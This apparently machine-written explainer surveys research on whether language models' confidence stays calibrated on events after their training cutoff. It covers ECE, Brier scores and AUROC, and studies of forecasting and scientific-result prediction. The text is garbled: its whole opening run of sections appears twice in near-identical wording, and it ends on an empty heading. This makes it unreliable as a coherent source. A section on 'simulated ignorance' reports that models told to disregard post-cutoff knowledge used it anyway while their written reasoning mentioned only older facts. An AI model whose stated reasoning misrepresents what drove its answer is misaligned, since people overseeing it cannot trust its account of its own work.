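# How reliable language models' confidence is on events after their training cutoff

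## What would it mean for confidence to degrade after the cutoff?

Nearly everything a large language model can recall about the world comes from a collection of text that ends at some date, called the model's training cutoff. People keep using the model for months or years afterwards, and many of their questions are about events after that date, such as who runs a company now, whether a bill passed, or what a central bank will do next month. The answers often come with a confidence, meaning a probability that the answer is right or that the event will happen. Whether people can rely on that number after the cutoff is mostly a matter for experiment, but we first have to decide what would count as a failure, and a drop in confidence does not by itself count as one.

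### Why a model's knowledge stops

Developers first collect text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, lists public web pages collected by the company's own crawler, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. In pretraining, a computer goes through this material and adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, to make each token that came next in the text slightly more probable. Post-training then turns the result into an assistant. After that, the developer normally doesn't change the weights, and answering questions doesn't change them either.

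Anthropic gives June 2026 as the training cutoff for this model, and OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* gives 30 April 2026 for GPT-6 Astra. Published cutoffs are only a rough guide to where a model's knowledge ends. For some models, Anthropic also publishes an earlier date, up to which it considers the model's knowledge reliable.

A model can use today's news if a user pastes it into a conversation, but it loses the information when the session ends. IT之家's *告别知识截止日* (2026), a Chinese news report on work at Google Research, describes this limit. It also reports that repeated training on new data can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which new material overwrites what the model could do before. Training a new model from scratch avoids forgetting, but Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) call the cost prohibitive in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a benchmark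 for dating what models know, cites impracticality and forgetting as the reasons major updates are rare.

Training a model on newer text may cause less forgetting than feared. Öncel and colleagues further trained six fairly small models with published weights on web text from after their cutoffs, then tested them on questions drawn from daily news. Five of the six improved on news from after the cutoff, and five improved on older news. Many individual answers changed in both directions. In the model that gained most, 25% of the true-or-false questions about later news went from wrong to right and 13% went from right to wrong, though some of these changes must be guessing, since guessing gets about half of such questions right. Such an update only moves the cutoff later. Google's proposed "sleep" phase, in which a model writes recent information into its weights, is meant to make updating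 more continuous, but it is only a research result so far.

### Lower confidence and worse confidence

Confidence can degrade by falling or by no longer matching accuracy, and only the second is a fault. Suppose a model gets 85% of questions about older news right, with an average confidence of 85%, but only 50% of questions about news from after its cutoff. If its average confidence also drops to 50%, the drop is appropriate because the model knows less. If its average confidence stays at 85%, it no longer matches the model's accuracy.

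The match between a model's confidence and its accuracy is called calibration. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) write the ideal as P(y = 1 | p = q) = q for every q, meaning that among all the events to which a model gives probability q, a share q should happen. After a cutoff, most people worry about overconfidence, where average confidence exceeds the share of right answers. But a model can also become underconfident. If its confidence drops to 20% while it still gets half its answers right, a user who ignores those answers loses the correct ones too.

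### Changed facts, unseen events and open events

How far confidence ought to fall depends on the question.

Some questions concern a fact that has changed since the cutoff. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) uses dated records of who held a post, and counts a fact as drifted if the holder at the model's cutoff differs from the holder on a later reference date. In one example, Llama 2, an older Meta model whose cutoff the paper puts at September 2022, was asked who governed Pennsylvania in 2024. It named Wolf, the governor at the cutoff, instead of Shapiro. Calibration is difficult in such cases because the model has learned the old answer well and its training text could not mark that answer as expired. A careful guesser could still do better by reasoning that governors serve fixed terms and that an election was due.

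Other questions are about events that took place after the cutoff, such as the result of a match. The training data contains no earlier answer that could have become outdated, so the model can only guess from background knowledge, and its confidence should usually be low.

Other questions are still undecided, such as whether a bill will pass by March, so even a perfectly informed person would be unsure of the answer.

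These cases involve both epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge, and aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) illustrates the difference with a die, since one can find out how many sides it has but not which number a fair die will land on. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, uses a fair coin, for which no further training data or context would allow a better forecast than 50%. When a fact has changed or the model hasn't seen an event, all of its uncertainty is epistemic, and the information in a newspaper would remove it. When an event is still open, some uncertainty would remain however much the model read. So a model might reasonably be 60% confident both about who won last month's election and about who will win next month's, and a web search could raise its confidence about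 last month's close to 100% while barely changing its confidence about next month's.

A model that cannot search has little way of telling whether an event after its cutoff has already happened, so researchers can test its forecasts on past events. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) took questions from Kalshi, a US exchange where people trade on the outcomes of events, and kept only those that closed after the latest cutoff among the five models tested. Nel prompted each model to act as a forecaster and could score the answers without waiting because the outcomes were already known. The method is sound as long as the cutoff dates are right and the models have no access to later news.

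### Getting a confidence out of a model

Researchers have four main ways of doing this, and the four often disagree.

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it for a number. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) describes a typical procedure, in which researchers show the model the question and its own full answer, ask for a score from 0 to 100, and divide by 100. The model can also hedge in words, but people interpret those words imprecisely. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) asked English speakers what range of probability a hedged answer conveyed, and the ranges were about 23 points wide on average.

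Even a numerical confidence can be misread if it is unclear which answer it refers to. Nel's prompt asked for a yes or no and then for the probability of yes, so a model sure of "no" should have written something near 0. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 seems to have given its confidence in whichever answer it chose, since it went below 50 on only one of 300 questions. If its numbers were probabilities of yes, it would have expected "yes" almost every time and been right about 40% of the time, because 40% of the questions resolved yes, but its accuracy was 65%. The calibration error that Nel reports for it, 0.395, is therefore probably much too high. Its numbers averaged 80, so overconfidence of about 15 points seems a better estimate.

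A second way to measure confidence is to read the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens instead of asking the model how confident it is. On a multiple-choice question, the probabilities of A, B, C and D are rescaled to add up to one. For free-form answers, one can average over all the tokens, but *I-CALM* (2026) points out that the result depends on the averaging rule and the length of the answer. A variant called P(True) shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and takes the probability of the token for "true". All of these methods need access to token probabilities, which companies often do not provide for their leading models.

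I don't expect any one method of measuring a model's confidence to be the best calibrated everywhere. On multiple-choice questions, Terranova and colleagues found that token probabilities were the best calibrated of the methods they compared and stated numbers the worst. In forecasting, Dai and colleagues found the reverse. For Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, P(True), a measure based on token probabilities, had a calibration error of 0.265, against 0.119 for the stated probability. They attribute this to the model writing out its reasoning first, by the end of which the token probabilities have clustered near 0 and 1.

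## What would it mean for confidence to degrade after the cutoff?

A language model learns nearly everything it can recall about the world from a large collection of text that ends at some date, called its training cutoff. People keep using the model for months or years afterwards, and many of their questions are about later events, such as who runs a company now, whether a bill passed, or what a central bank will do next month. The answers often come with a confidence, meaning a probability that the answer is right or that the event will happen. Whether people can rely on that number after the cutoff is mostly a matter for experiment, but we first have to decide what would count as a failure, and a drop in confidence is not enough to count as one.

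### Why a model's knowledge stops

Developers first collect text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, lists public web pages collected by the company's own crawler, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. In pretraining, a computer uses this text to adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, so that the model assigns a slightly higher probability to the token that came next. Post-training then turns the result into an assistant. Developers normally don't change the weights after that, and answering questions doesn't change them either.

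Anthropic gives June 2026 as the cutoff for this model, and OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* gives 30 April 2026 for that model. These dates are only a rough guide to where a model's knowledge ends. For some models, Anthropic also publishes an earlier date, up to which it considers the model's knowledge reliable.

A model can use today's news if a user pastes it into a conversation, but the information is gone when the session ends. IT之家's *告别知识截止日* (2026), a Chinese news report on work at Google Research, describes this limit and the problem with further training. Repeatedly training a model on new data can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which new material overwrites what the model could do before. Retraining from scratch avoids this, but *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (Öncel, Ali and colleagues, 2026) calls the cost prohibitive. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a benchmark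 for dating what models know, cites impracticality and forgetting as the reasons major updates are rare.

Training a model on newer text may cause less forgetting than feared. Öncel and colleagues took six fairly small open-weight models, trained them further on web text from after their cutoffs, and tested them on questions from daily news. Five of the six improved on news from after the cutoff, and five improved on older news. In the model that gained most, 25% of the true-or-false questions about later news went from wrong to right and 13% went from right to wrong, though some of these changes must be due to guessing, since random answers would be right half the time. An update like this only moves the cutoff to a later date. Google's proposed "sleep" phase, in which a model writes recent information into its weights, is meant to make updates more continuous, but it is only a research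 result so far.

### Lower confidence and worse confidence

Confidence can degrade after the cutoff by falling or by no longer matching accuracy, and only the second is a fault. Suppose a model gets 85% of questions about older news right, with an average confidence of 85%, but only 50% right on news from after its cutoff. If its average confidence also drops to 50%, that is appropriate, because the model knows less about the newer events. If its average confidence stays at 85%, the model has become overconfident.

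Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) defines perfect calibration as P(y = 1 | p = q) = q for every q, which means that among all the events to which a model gives probability q, a share q should happen. The natural worry after a cutoff is overconfidence, where average confidence exceeds the share of right answers. But confidence can also fall too far. A model whose confidence drops to 20% while it still gets half its answers right is underconfident, and a user who ignores those answers discards many correct ones.

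### Changed facts, unseen events and open events

How far confidence ought to fall depends on the question.

Some facts change after a model's cutoff. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) uses dated records of who held a post, and defines a fact as drifted if the holder at the model's cutoff differs from the holder on a later reference date. In one example, Llama 2, an older Meta model whose cutoff is given in the paper as September 2022, was asked who governed Pennsylvania in 2024. It answered Wolf, the governor at the cutoff, but the correct answer was Shapiro. Calibration is difficult in such cases because the model has learned the old answer well and its training text could not show that the answer had expired. A careful guesser could still find reason to doubt it, since governors serve fixed terms and an election was due.

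Other questions are about the outcome of an event after the cutoff, such as a match. They have no earlier answer that could have become outdated, so the model can only guess from background knowledge, and its confidence should usually be low.

Other events are still undecided, like whether a bill will pass by March, so even a very well-informed person would be unsure of the outcome.

These cases involve two sorts of uncertainty: epistemic, which comes from missing knowledge, and aleatoric, which comes from chance. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) illustrates them with a die. One could find out how many sides it has, but not which number a fair die will land on. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, uses a fair coin, for which no further training data or context would allow a better forecast than 50%. When a fact has changed or the model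 hasn't seen an event, all of its uncertainty is epistemic, and reading the news would remove it. When an event is still open, some uncertainty would remain however much the model read. So a model might properly give 60% to its pick for last month's election and 60% to its pick for next month's, though a web search could settle the first and might barely change the second.

A model that cannot search has little way of knowing whether an event after its cutoff has already happened, so researchers can test its forecasting on questions whose outcomes are known. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, took questions from Kalshi, a US exchange where people trade on the outcomes of events, and kept only those that closed after the latest cutoff among the five models tested. Nel then prompted each model to act as a forecaster. The method is sound as long as the cutoff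 dates are right and the models have no access to later news.

### Getting a confidence out of a model

Researchers have four main ways of doing this, and the results often disagree.

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it for a number. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) describes a typical procedure, which is to show the model the question and its own full answer, ask for a score from 0 to 100, and divide by 100. The model can also hedge in words, but readers interpret those words loosely. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) asked annotators what range of probability a hedged English answer conveyed, and the ranges were about 23 points wide on average.

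Even a numerical confidence can mislead if it is unclear which answer it refers to. Nel's prompt asked for a yes or no and then for the probability of yes, so a model that answered "no" with high confidence should have given a number near 0. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 seems to have given its confidence in whichever answer it chose. Its number fell below 50 on only one of 300 questions. If these numbers were probabilities of yes, they would amount to predicting "yes" almost every time, which would have been right about 40% of the time, since 40% of the questions resolved yes. Its actual accuracy was 65%. The calibration error that Nel reports for it, 0.395, is therefore probably much too high. Its average number was 80, so it was more likely overconfident by about 15 points.

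Instead of asking a model how confident it is, researchers can also use the probabilities it assigns to tokens. For a multiple-choice question, they take the probabilities of A, B, C and D and rescale them to add up to one. For a free-form answer, they can average over all the tokens, but the result depends on the averaging rule and the length of the answer (*I-CALM*, 2026). In a variant called P(True), they show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and take the probability of the token for "true". All these methods require access to token probabilities, which companies often do not provide for their leading models.

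A model's token probabilities can be better or worse calibrated than the confidence it states. On multiple-choice questions, Terranova and colleagues found that token probabilities were the best calibrated of the signals they compared and stated numbers the worst. Dai and colleagues found the reverse in forecasting, where the calibration error for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B was 0.265 for P(True), a measure based on token probabilities, and 0.119 for the stated probability. Their explanation is that the model writes out its reasoning first, and by the end of it the token probabilities have moved towards 0 and 1.

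Measuring agreement among repeated samples requires no special access to the model, though the extra samples cost money. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, drew ten answers to each question and measured how much they differed in meaning. A model that gives ten different answers is presumably guessing. It is less safe to assume that a model that repeats one answer knows it, especially when the fact has changed, because a model that names Wolf all ten times looks certain even if that answer is out of date.

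Finally, researchers can let the model abstain and see when it does. Ghosh and colleagues offered 1 point for a right answer, minus 2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass. If the chance of being right is p, answering scores p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2 on average, so it beats passing only when p is above two-thirds. They tested five small models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, which stated a confidence of 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 responses, yet passed on 27% of those questions. Larger models may well be more consistent. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that token probabilities and stated confidence each independently helped predict abstention, though stated confidence was the weaker guide to accuracy.

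Abstention also depends on how readily a model guesses, which can change from one version to the next. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without search, and gives more right and more wrong answers.

### Scoring the result

Expected calibration error (ECE) puts a number on calibration. One sorts the predictions into groups with similar confidence, often ten of them, and compares confidence with accuracy in each:

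ECE = Σ (n/N) × |accuracy − average confidence|

The sum runs over the groups, n is the number of predictions in a group and N the number overall. Zero is perfect. The Brier score works on single predictions instead:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

Here p is the confidence, and y is 1 if the answer was right (or the event happened) and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and a model that always gives 50% confidence scores 0.25.

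Discrimination is the ability of confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, explain as a bet. Draw one right and one wrong answer at random and bet that the right one has the higher confidence. The AUROC is how often the bet wins, with ties counting half:

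AUROC = P(p of right answer > p of wrong answer) + ½ P(the two are equal)

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving them all would not change it but could make the ECE much worse. Elbadry and colleagues used AUROC for a related task, telling changed facts from unchanged ones. Existing methods based on correctness, uncertainty and consistency scored between 0.49 and 0.56 across six models, which is close to chance.

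Now take a model that gives 90% to every answer. Before the cutoff it is right 90% of the time. Its Brier score is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09, and its ECE is zero. After the cutoff it is right 60% of the time and still gives 90%. The Brier score becomes 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33, and the ECE is 0.30. Had it switched to 60%, it would have scored 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. So miscalibration costs 0.09, which is the square of 0.9 minus 0.6. (That this equals the score before the cutoff is a coincidence.)

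In general, a model that is right with frequency a and always states q has an expected Brier score of a(1 − a) + (q − a)². The second term is zero only when q equals a, so the score rewards honest probabilities. In the example, the score rose by 0.24, but a perfectly calibrated model's score would still have risen by 0.15 because it was right less often. A worse Brier score after the cutoff is therefore weak evidence that a model is poorly calibrated.

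When confidence varies from question to question, a third term comes in. Murphy worked out the general form in 1973 for weather forecasts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is ECE with squares in place of absolute gaps, so lower is better despite the name. Resolution is the average squared distance between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy, and it is high when confidence sorts the answers well. Uncertainty is the overall accuracy times one minus itself. It lumps chance and missing knowledge together. (The formula is exact when all predictions in a group share one value.)

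Ghosh and colleagues applied this to 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right, so the uncertainty term is about 0.20 in every row:

| Signal | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, in words | 0.033 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Classifier reading the model's internal states | 0.034 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.068 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

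Stated confidence has the best expected calibration error (ECE) and agreement has the worst, but the ranking reverses under the Brier score. After recalibration, stated confidence mostly stayed close to the overall success rate, much as a forecaster might give the average chance of rain every day. That keeps ECE low but does little to show which answers to believe.

The uncertainty term also makes Brier scores hard to compare across sets of questions. In Nel's sample, 40% of the questions resolved yes, so forecasting 40% every time scores 0.24. In Dai and colleagues' test set, 17% resolved yes, so forecasting 17% every time scores 0.14.

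Mixing questions from before and after the cutoff can also hide miscalibration and make discrimination look better than it is within each period. A model that always gives 75% confidence, and is right 90% of the time before the cutoff and 60% after, has an ECE of zero on an equal mix, even though its confidence is off by 15 points in each period. A model that gives 90% before the cutoff and 60% after, and is right at exactly those rates, has an AUROC of 0.70 on the same mix but 0.50 within either period. Its confidence distinguishes old questions from new ones, but does not help a user pick out the right answers among the new ones.

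## How much do accuracy and calibration change at the cutoff?

Since at least 2021, researchers have compared how language models perform on data from before and after their training cutoff. Their results range from a sharp drop after the cutoff to a clear improvement. Most of them measured accuracy and not confidence, so much of the evidence on calibration is indirect.

### Early results

In 2021, a common way to judge a language model was by its perplexity, which measures how well it predicts text it hasn't seen. One takes the probability p that the model gave to each word that actually came next, and computes

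perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p)

where N is the number of words. A model that always divides its probability equally among 20 words, one of which is right, has a perplexity of 20. Lower is better.

Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Gap*, used perplexity to measure how much an old cutoff worsens a model's predictions. They trained two copies of a small model on equal amounts of text. One copy's text stopped in September 2017, while the other's included articles from 2018 and 2019. They then tested both copies on other articles from those two years. The out-of-date copy's perplexity was 6% higher on one collection of news, 8% higher on scientific abstracts and 16% higher on a larger collection of news. In the last case it was 21.3 instead of 18.4, so the typical probability given to the right word was 4.7% instead of 5.4%.

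The gap widened as the articles got newer. It grew fastest for proper nouns and numbers, and faster for politics and sport than for lifestyle. Words that were new or had suddenly become common, such as "Novichok", had a perplexity of 110, against 22 for all words. A 60% larger model made better predictions overall but went out of date just as fast.

Like the Brier score, perplexity gets worse when a model knows less, even if the model is perfectly calibrated.

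Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) came closer to testing confidence in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*. They built TempLAMA, a set of 50,310 fill-in-the-blank queries about facts that change, such as which club Cristiano Ronaldo plays for in a given year. They trained versions of Google's T5 model on news from 2010 to 2018 and tested them on those years and on 2019 and 2020. On a scale of 0 to 100 for overlap with the right answer, an ordinary version scored 28.1 for the training years and 19.8 for the later ones. A version trained with the year written before each text fell from 29.6 to 22.2. Neither could give the new answer when a fact had changed after 2018. The dated version did better only because it was more likely to keep answers that were still correct.

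They then tested whether the models were less sure of facts that tend to change. They took queries that a model had answered correctly for 2018, changed the year to each year from 2019 to 2029, and tracked the probability of the 2018 answer. That probability fell for every model. In the dated version, it fell faster for facts with several answers since 2010 than for facts with only one.

A second test used 86 queries whose answers were all cities or countries. Some answers change often (where the NBA All-Star Game takes place), some rarely (which city an athlete plays in) and some practically never (where the Space Needle is). The test measured entropy, which is low when a model puts nearly all its probability on one answer and high when it spreads the probability widely. A baseline model without the news training had the same low entropy for all three kinds of query, whatever the year, so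 it stayed confident as its answers went out of date. The models trained on news became less confident as the year advanced, especially about facts that change often.

So even a small model can learn from text that some facts expire sooner than others. But the test used only 86 queries, and Dhingra and colleagues point out that entropy also depends on how many answers a query could have. The test also covered only the direction of the change, because most of the years in the queries were still in the future and nobody could yet check whether confidence fell by the right amount. Each query also stated the year, which helped the models.

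### A gradual decline on daily news

In *Are LLMs Prescient?*, Dai, Teehan and Ren (2025) studied newer models over a longer period. Their benchmark, Daily Oracle, uses a language model to turn each day's news into questions, such as who would go on the New York Mets' injured list before a certain game. They tested eight models on 31,510 questions about events from January 2020 to December 2024. Over that period, average accuracy fell from 64.7% to 50.7% on true-or-false questions, where guessing gets 50%, and from 58.3% to 51.7% on multiple-choice questions, where guessing gets 25%.

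Much of this decline came before the cutoffs. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a cutoff of April 2024, correctly answered 81% of the true-or-false questions about 2020, 74% of those about 2023 and 64% of those about 2024. Dai and colleagues suggest that training data contains less text about recent periods, partly because more websites now block the programs that collect it.

They also say that the decline became steeper after the cutoff, but their yearly figures support this only weakly. Five models have a known cutoff, and each was tested on true-or-false and multiple-choice questions. The decline was steeper after the cutoff in six of these ten cases. For example, the multiple-choice accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4 fell by about 4% per year before the cutoff and 19% per year after it, but its true-or-false accuracy fell by 6% per year before and 2% per year after.

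Giving the models news articles raised their accuracy but didn't remove the decline. In one condition, a search program supplied up to five relevant articles from before the day of the event. In another, the models got the article the question was made from, which contained the answer. Accuracy then came close to 90%, but for most models it was still lower on later questions. Dai and colleagues think the models have become worse at understanding current text. That may be part of the reason, but Lazaridou and colleagues saw no such effect over a shorter gap. They gave two models news articles from 2009 and questions about them, and the model whose training text ended in 2008 scored exactly the same as the one whose text ran to the end of 2009. Daily Oracle's later questions may also simply be harder, which can't be ruled out from its accuracy figures alone.

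Dai and colleagues also counted every refusal as wrong, having told the models to give definite answers. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from the French company Mistral, refused 14% to 28% of the questions when it had no articles, and its true-or-false accuracy for 2024 was only 36%, well below what guessing would get. Refusing is arguably the right response to a question about an event the model has never heard of. For models that refuse such questions, accuracy falls partly because they become less willing to guess.

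### A sharp drop on forecasting questions

We can check whether later questions are harder by seeing how well people do on them. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 477 yes-or-no questions from tournaments on Metaculus, a forecasting website. (The paper's data section gives 470, but its table of sample sizes adds up to 477.) Of the 477 questions, 201 resolved before the earliest of the models' cutoffs and 276 after the latest.

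The models' average Brier score was 0.11 on the earlier questions and 0.24 on the later ones, where always saying 50% would score 0.25. Li and colleagues also scored human forecasts on Metaculus, using only those made in the first two weeks of each question to exclude any made when the outcome was nearly known. These scored 0.232 on the earlier questions and 0.243 on the later ones. So the later questions were about as hard as the earlier ones, and the models had done well on the earlier ones because they had already learned many of the outcomes.

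The timing of the drop supports this. The two models that Li and colleagues followed quarter by quarter each got worse at its own cutoff, whereas both should have got worse at the same time if the world had become harder to predict. The Brier score, where lower is better, rose by about 0.13 after September 2024 for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and by about 0.17 after January 2025 for DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese open model. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, after GPT-5.1's cutoff but before DeepSeek-V3.2's, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204. On questions from after both cutoffs, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.23 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.21, so DeepSeek-V3.2 isn't the better forecaster in general.

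The paper probably misclassifies some events as seen or unseen. One of its examples of an unseen event is a ceasefire that Israel and Lebanon reached before the end of 2024, but it gives January 2025 as the cutoff of the model in that example, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model's reasoning cited a report from 25 November 2024 that a deal was close. Such mistakes, like errors in stated cutoffs, would usually make a drop look smaller or more gradual than it is.

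A rise in Brier score from 0.11 to 0.24 doesn't show that calibration got much worse. A model that always gives 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time scores 0.24, but so does a badly overconfident one that always gives 87% and is right 70% of the time. Li and colleagues measured Brier scores, not calibration error, so their main result shows how much less the models knew after the cutoff, but not whether their confidence fell to match.

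Their examples suggest that it sometimes does. Asked whether a new country would join NATO in 2023, before its cutoff, Gemini 2.5 Flash recalled which parliaments had ratified the accession and correctly gave a probability of 100%. Asked whether any country would sign the Artemis Accords, an agreement on space exploration, in June 2025, it reasoned that about one country a month had been signing and gave 67%. If signings come at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in a month is 1 − e⁻¹, or 63%, so the forecast was reasonable even though no country signed.

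### Why models can't be told to forget

Few questions have resolved since newer models' cutoffs, so some researchers have instead used older events and told the model to ignore everything it learned after a certain date. The NATO question comes from a test of this method, in which Li and colleagues told the models to use only knowledge from before January 2023. Gemini 2.5 Flash used later knowledge anyway.

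Across all the models, the instruction closed only 48% of the gap between earlier and later questions. (The average of 0.11 on earlier questions seems to come from runs without the instruction. One table in the paper implies the opposite, but the gaps reported for runs with the instruction are mostly well below 0.13.) Also asking the models to reason step by step made little difference. An automated check found that about 98% of the written reasoning did not refer to anything after the date, but the forecasts were still too good. The remaining gap was larger for models trained specifically for reasoning (0.086) than for the others (0.064).

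The likely reason is that an instruction affects what a model writes but doesn't change its weights. If the weights make the true outcome seem more plausible, the model can reach it through an argument that mentions only old facts. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found further signs that models don't check each fact against the date. The wording and position of the instruction shouldn't matter to a model that did, but both affected the results. Telling a model to use only information from before a date worked better than telling it to assume that today is that date, and putting the instruction before the question worked better than putting it after.

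Better prompts help somewhat. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, asked models to restate their pretended cutoff before answering. This raised the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 51% to 65% on questions where later knowledge was only indirectly relevant. Asking it to think step by step lowered the rate to 25%, perhaps because the model recalled later events while reasoning. Ding and colleagues had more success by training two fairly small models to criticise answers that used later knowledge, which reduced such leaks by about 40 percentage points. Events that the model really hasn't seen are still much safer for measuring confidence after the cutoff.

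### Small changes on scientific results

*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares calibration on both sides of the cutoff. Its benchmark, CUSP, covers 4,760 scientific results that became public between January 2024 and March 2026. Most come from *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell* or from lists of popular AI papers. For a typical result, models predict whether someone will show it by a certain date, which of four methods will achieve it, and when it will appear. They also answer a version of the yes-or-no question with a detail changed so that the original paper no longer supports the claim.

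Accuracy changed much less than on the Metaculus questions. On yes-or-no questions, counting original and altered versions equally, GPT-5.4 (a predecessor of GPT-6 Astra) got 50.3% right before its cutoff and 49.1% after, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 49.5% before and 52.6% after. All four scores are close to what guessing would get. On multiple-choice questions, where guessing would get 25%, GPT-5.4 fell from 83.0% before its cutoff to 79.2% after, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 76.2% to 69.9%.

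The yes-or-no questions are hard but not impossible. Wu and colleagues asked people and GPT-4o about 100 results in AI, giving both the same documents from before the cutoff. People got 73% right and GPT-4o got 52.5%. Some of the people may have partly remembered the papers, although they were told to skip any they recognised.

Wu and colleagues also report the calibration of three models on 500 of the results. The table shows the models' figures without web search. Negative numbers in the last two columns mean underconfidence.

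| Model | Questions | ECE before | ECE after | Overconfidence before | Overconfidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Yes/no, original | 0.109 | 0.152 | 0.067 | 0.071 |
| GPT-5.4 | Yes/no, altered | 0.338 | 0.211 | 0.338 | 0.211 |
| GPT-5.4 | Multiple choice | 0.040 | 0.041 | 0.003 | −0.005 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes/no, original | 0.401 | 0.448 | 0.401 | 0.448 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes/no, altered | 0.187 | 0.193 | 0.053 | −0.119 |
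| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Multiple choice | 0.074 | 0.040 | −0.051 | −0.008 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Yes/no, original | 0.215 | 0.221 | 0.213 | 0.045 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Yes/no, altered | 0.497 | 0.564 | −0.039 | 0.141 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Multiple choice | 0.252 | 0.332 | 0.246 | 0.332 |

On the original yes-or-no questions, calibration error rose after the cutoff for all three models, though hardly at all for DeepSeek R1. These rows are weak evidence that models become worse calibrated on new science, because every original question resolved yes and every altered one resolved no. A model that answered "yes" with 90% confidence to everything would have an ECE of 0.10 on the original questions and 0.90 on the altered ones, regardless of what it knew. Wu and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 did lean towards yes, while most of the other models leaned towards no. This fits the table, where GPT-5.4 has its larger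 error on the altered questions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the original ones.

Pooling the two versions would cancel out the lean. Overconfidence can be pooled this way because it is a difference between averages, but the published ECE figures can't. With equal weight on each version, GPT-5.4 was overconfident by 20 points before its cutoff and 14 after. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 23 points to 16, and DeepSeek R1 stayed at 9. All three models were overconfident on yes-or-no questions, but by this measure none became more overconfident after its cutoff.

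The samples are also small. Only 123 of the 500 results came after GPT-5.4's cutoff, so chance alone can easily move measured accuracy by 4 or 5 points, which is about as much as the model's ECE rose (from 0.109 to 0.152). ECE also tends to be higher in small samples, because random deviations within each group of predictions count as errors.

The multiple-choice rows are better evidence because the correct option varies, so a bias towards one answer doesn't matter. GPT-5.4 stayed well calibrated, but its answers about the newer results were slightly less accurate, which raised its Brier score from 0.114 to 0.133. Claude Sonnet 4.5's calibration improved slightly, while DeepSeek R1's overconfidence grew from 25 points to 33.

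Wu and colleagues also let the models search the web, either freely or only for pages from before the model's cutoff. The caption of their calibration table names two values per cell, but the cells hold three. The figures here are based on the assumption that these values follow the order given for the accuracy table, which is no search, free search and restricted search. The numbers fit that order. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on original yes-or-no questions about results from after the cutoff, the third value is 0.426. This is close to the 0.448 without search, as expected if the model could search only pages from before the cutoff, which could not have contained those results.

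For results from before the cutoff, restricted search worked nearly as well as free search, presumably because it could still find the papers themselves. GPT-5.4's multiple-choice accuracy rose from 85% to 94% with restricted search and to 97% with free search. For later results, its accuracy rose from 82% to 92% with free search but was 77% with restricted search. With restricted search, the model's ECE was also 0.082 instead of 0.041. That difference may be due to chance. DeepSeek R1 did benefit from older pages, with accuracy rising from 57% to 64%.

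Free search made GPT-5.4 more inclined to answer yes to yes-or-no questions about later results, so it looked well calibrated when the answer was always yes. Its ECE fell from 0.152 to 0.039 on the original questions but rose from 0.211 to 0.527 on the altered versions. One altered question asked whether a method would show a certain effect in catalysts "for particle sizes below 2 nm", a condition that isn't in the real paper. GPT-5.4 found the paper, overlooked the added condition and answered yes.

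### Better results on later claims

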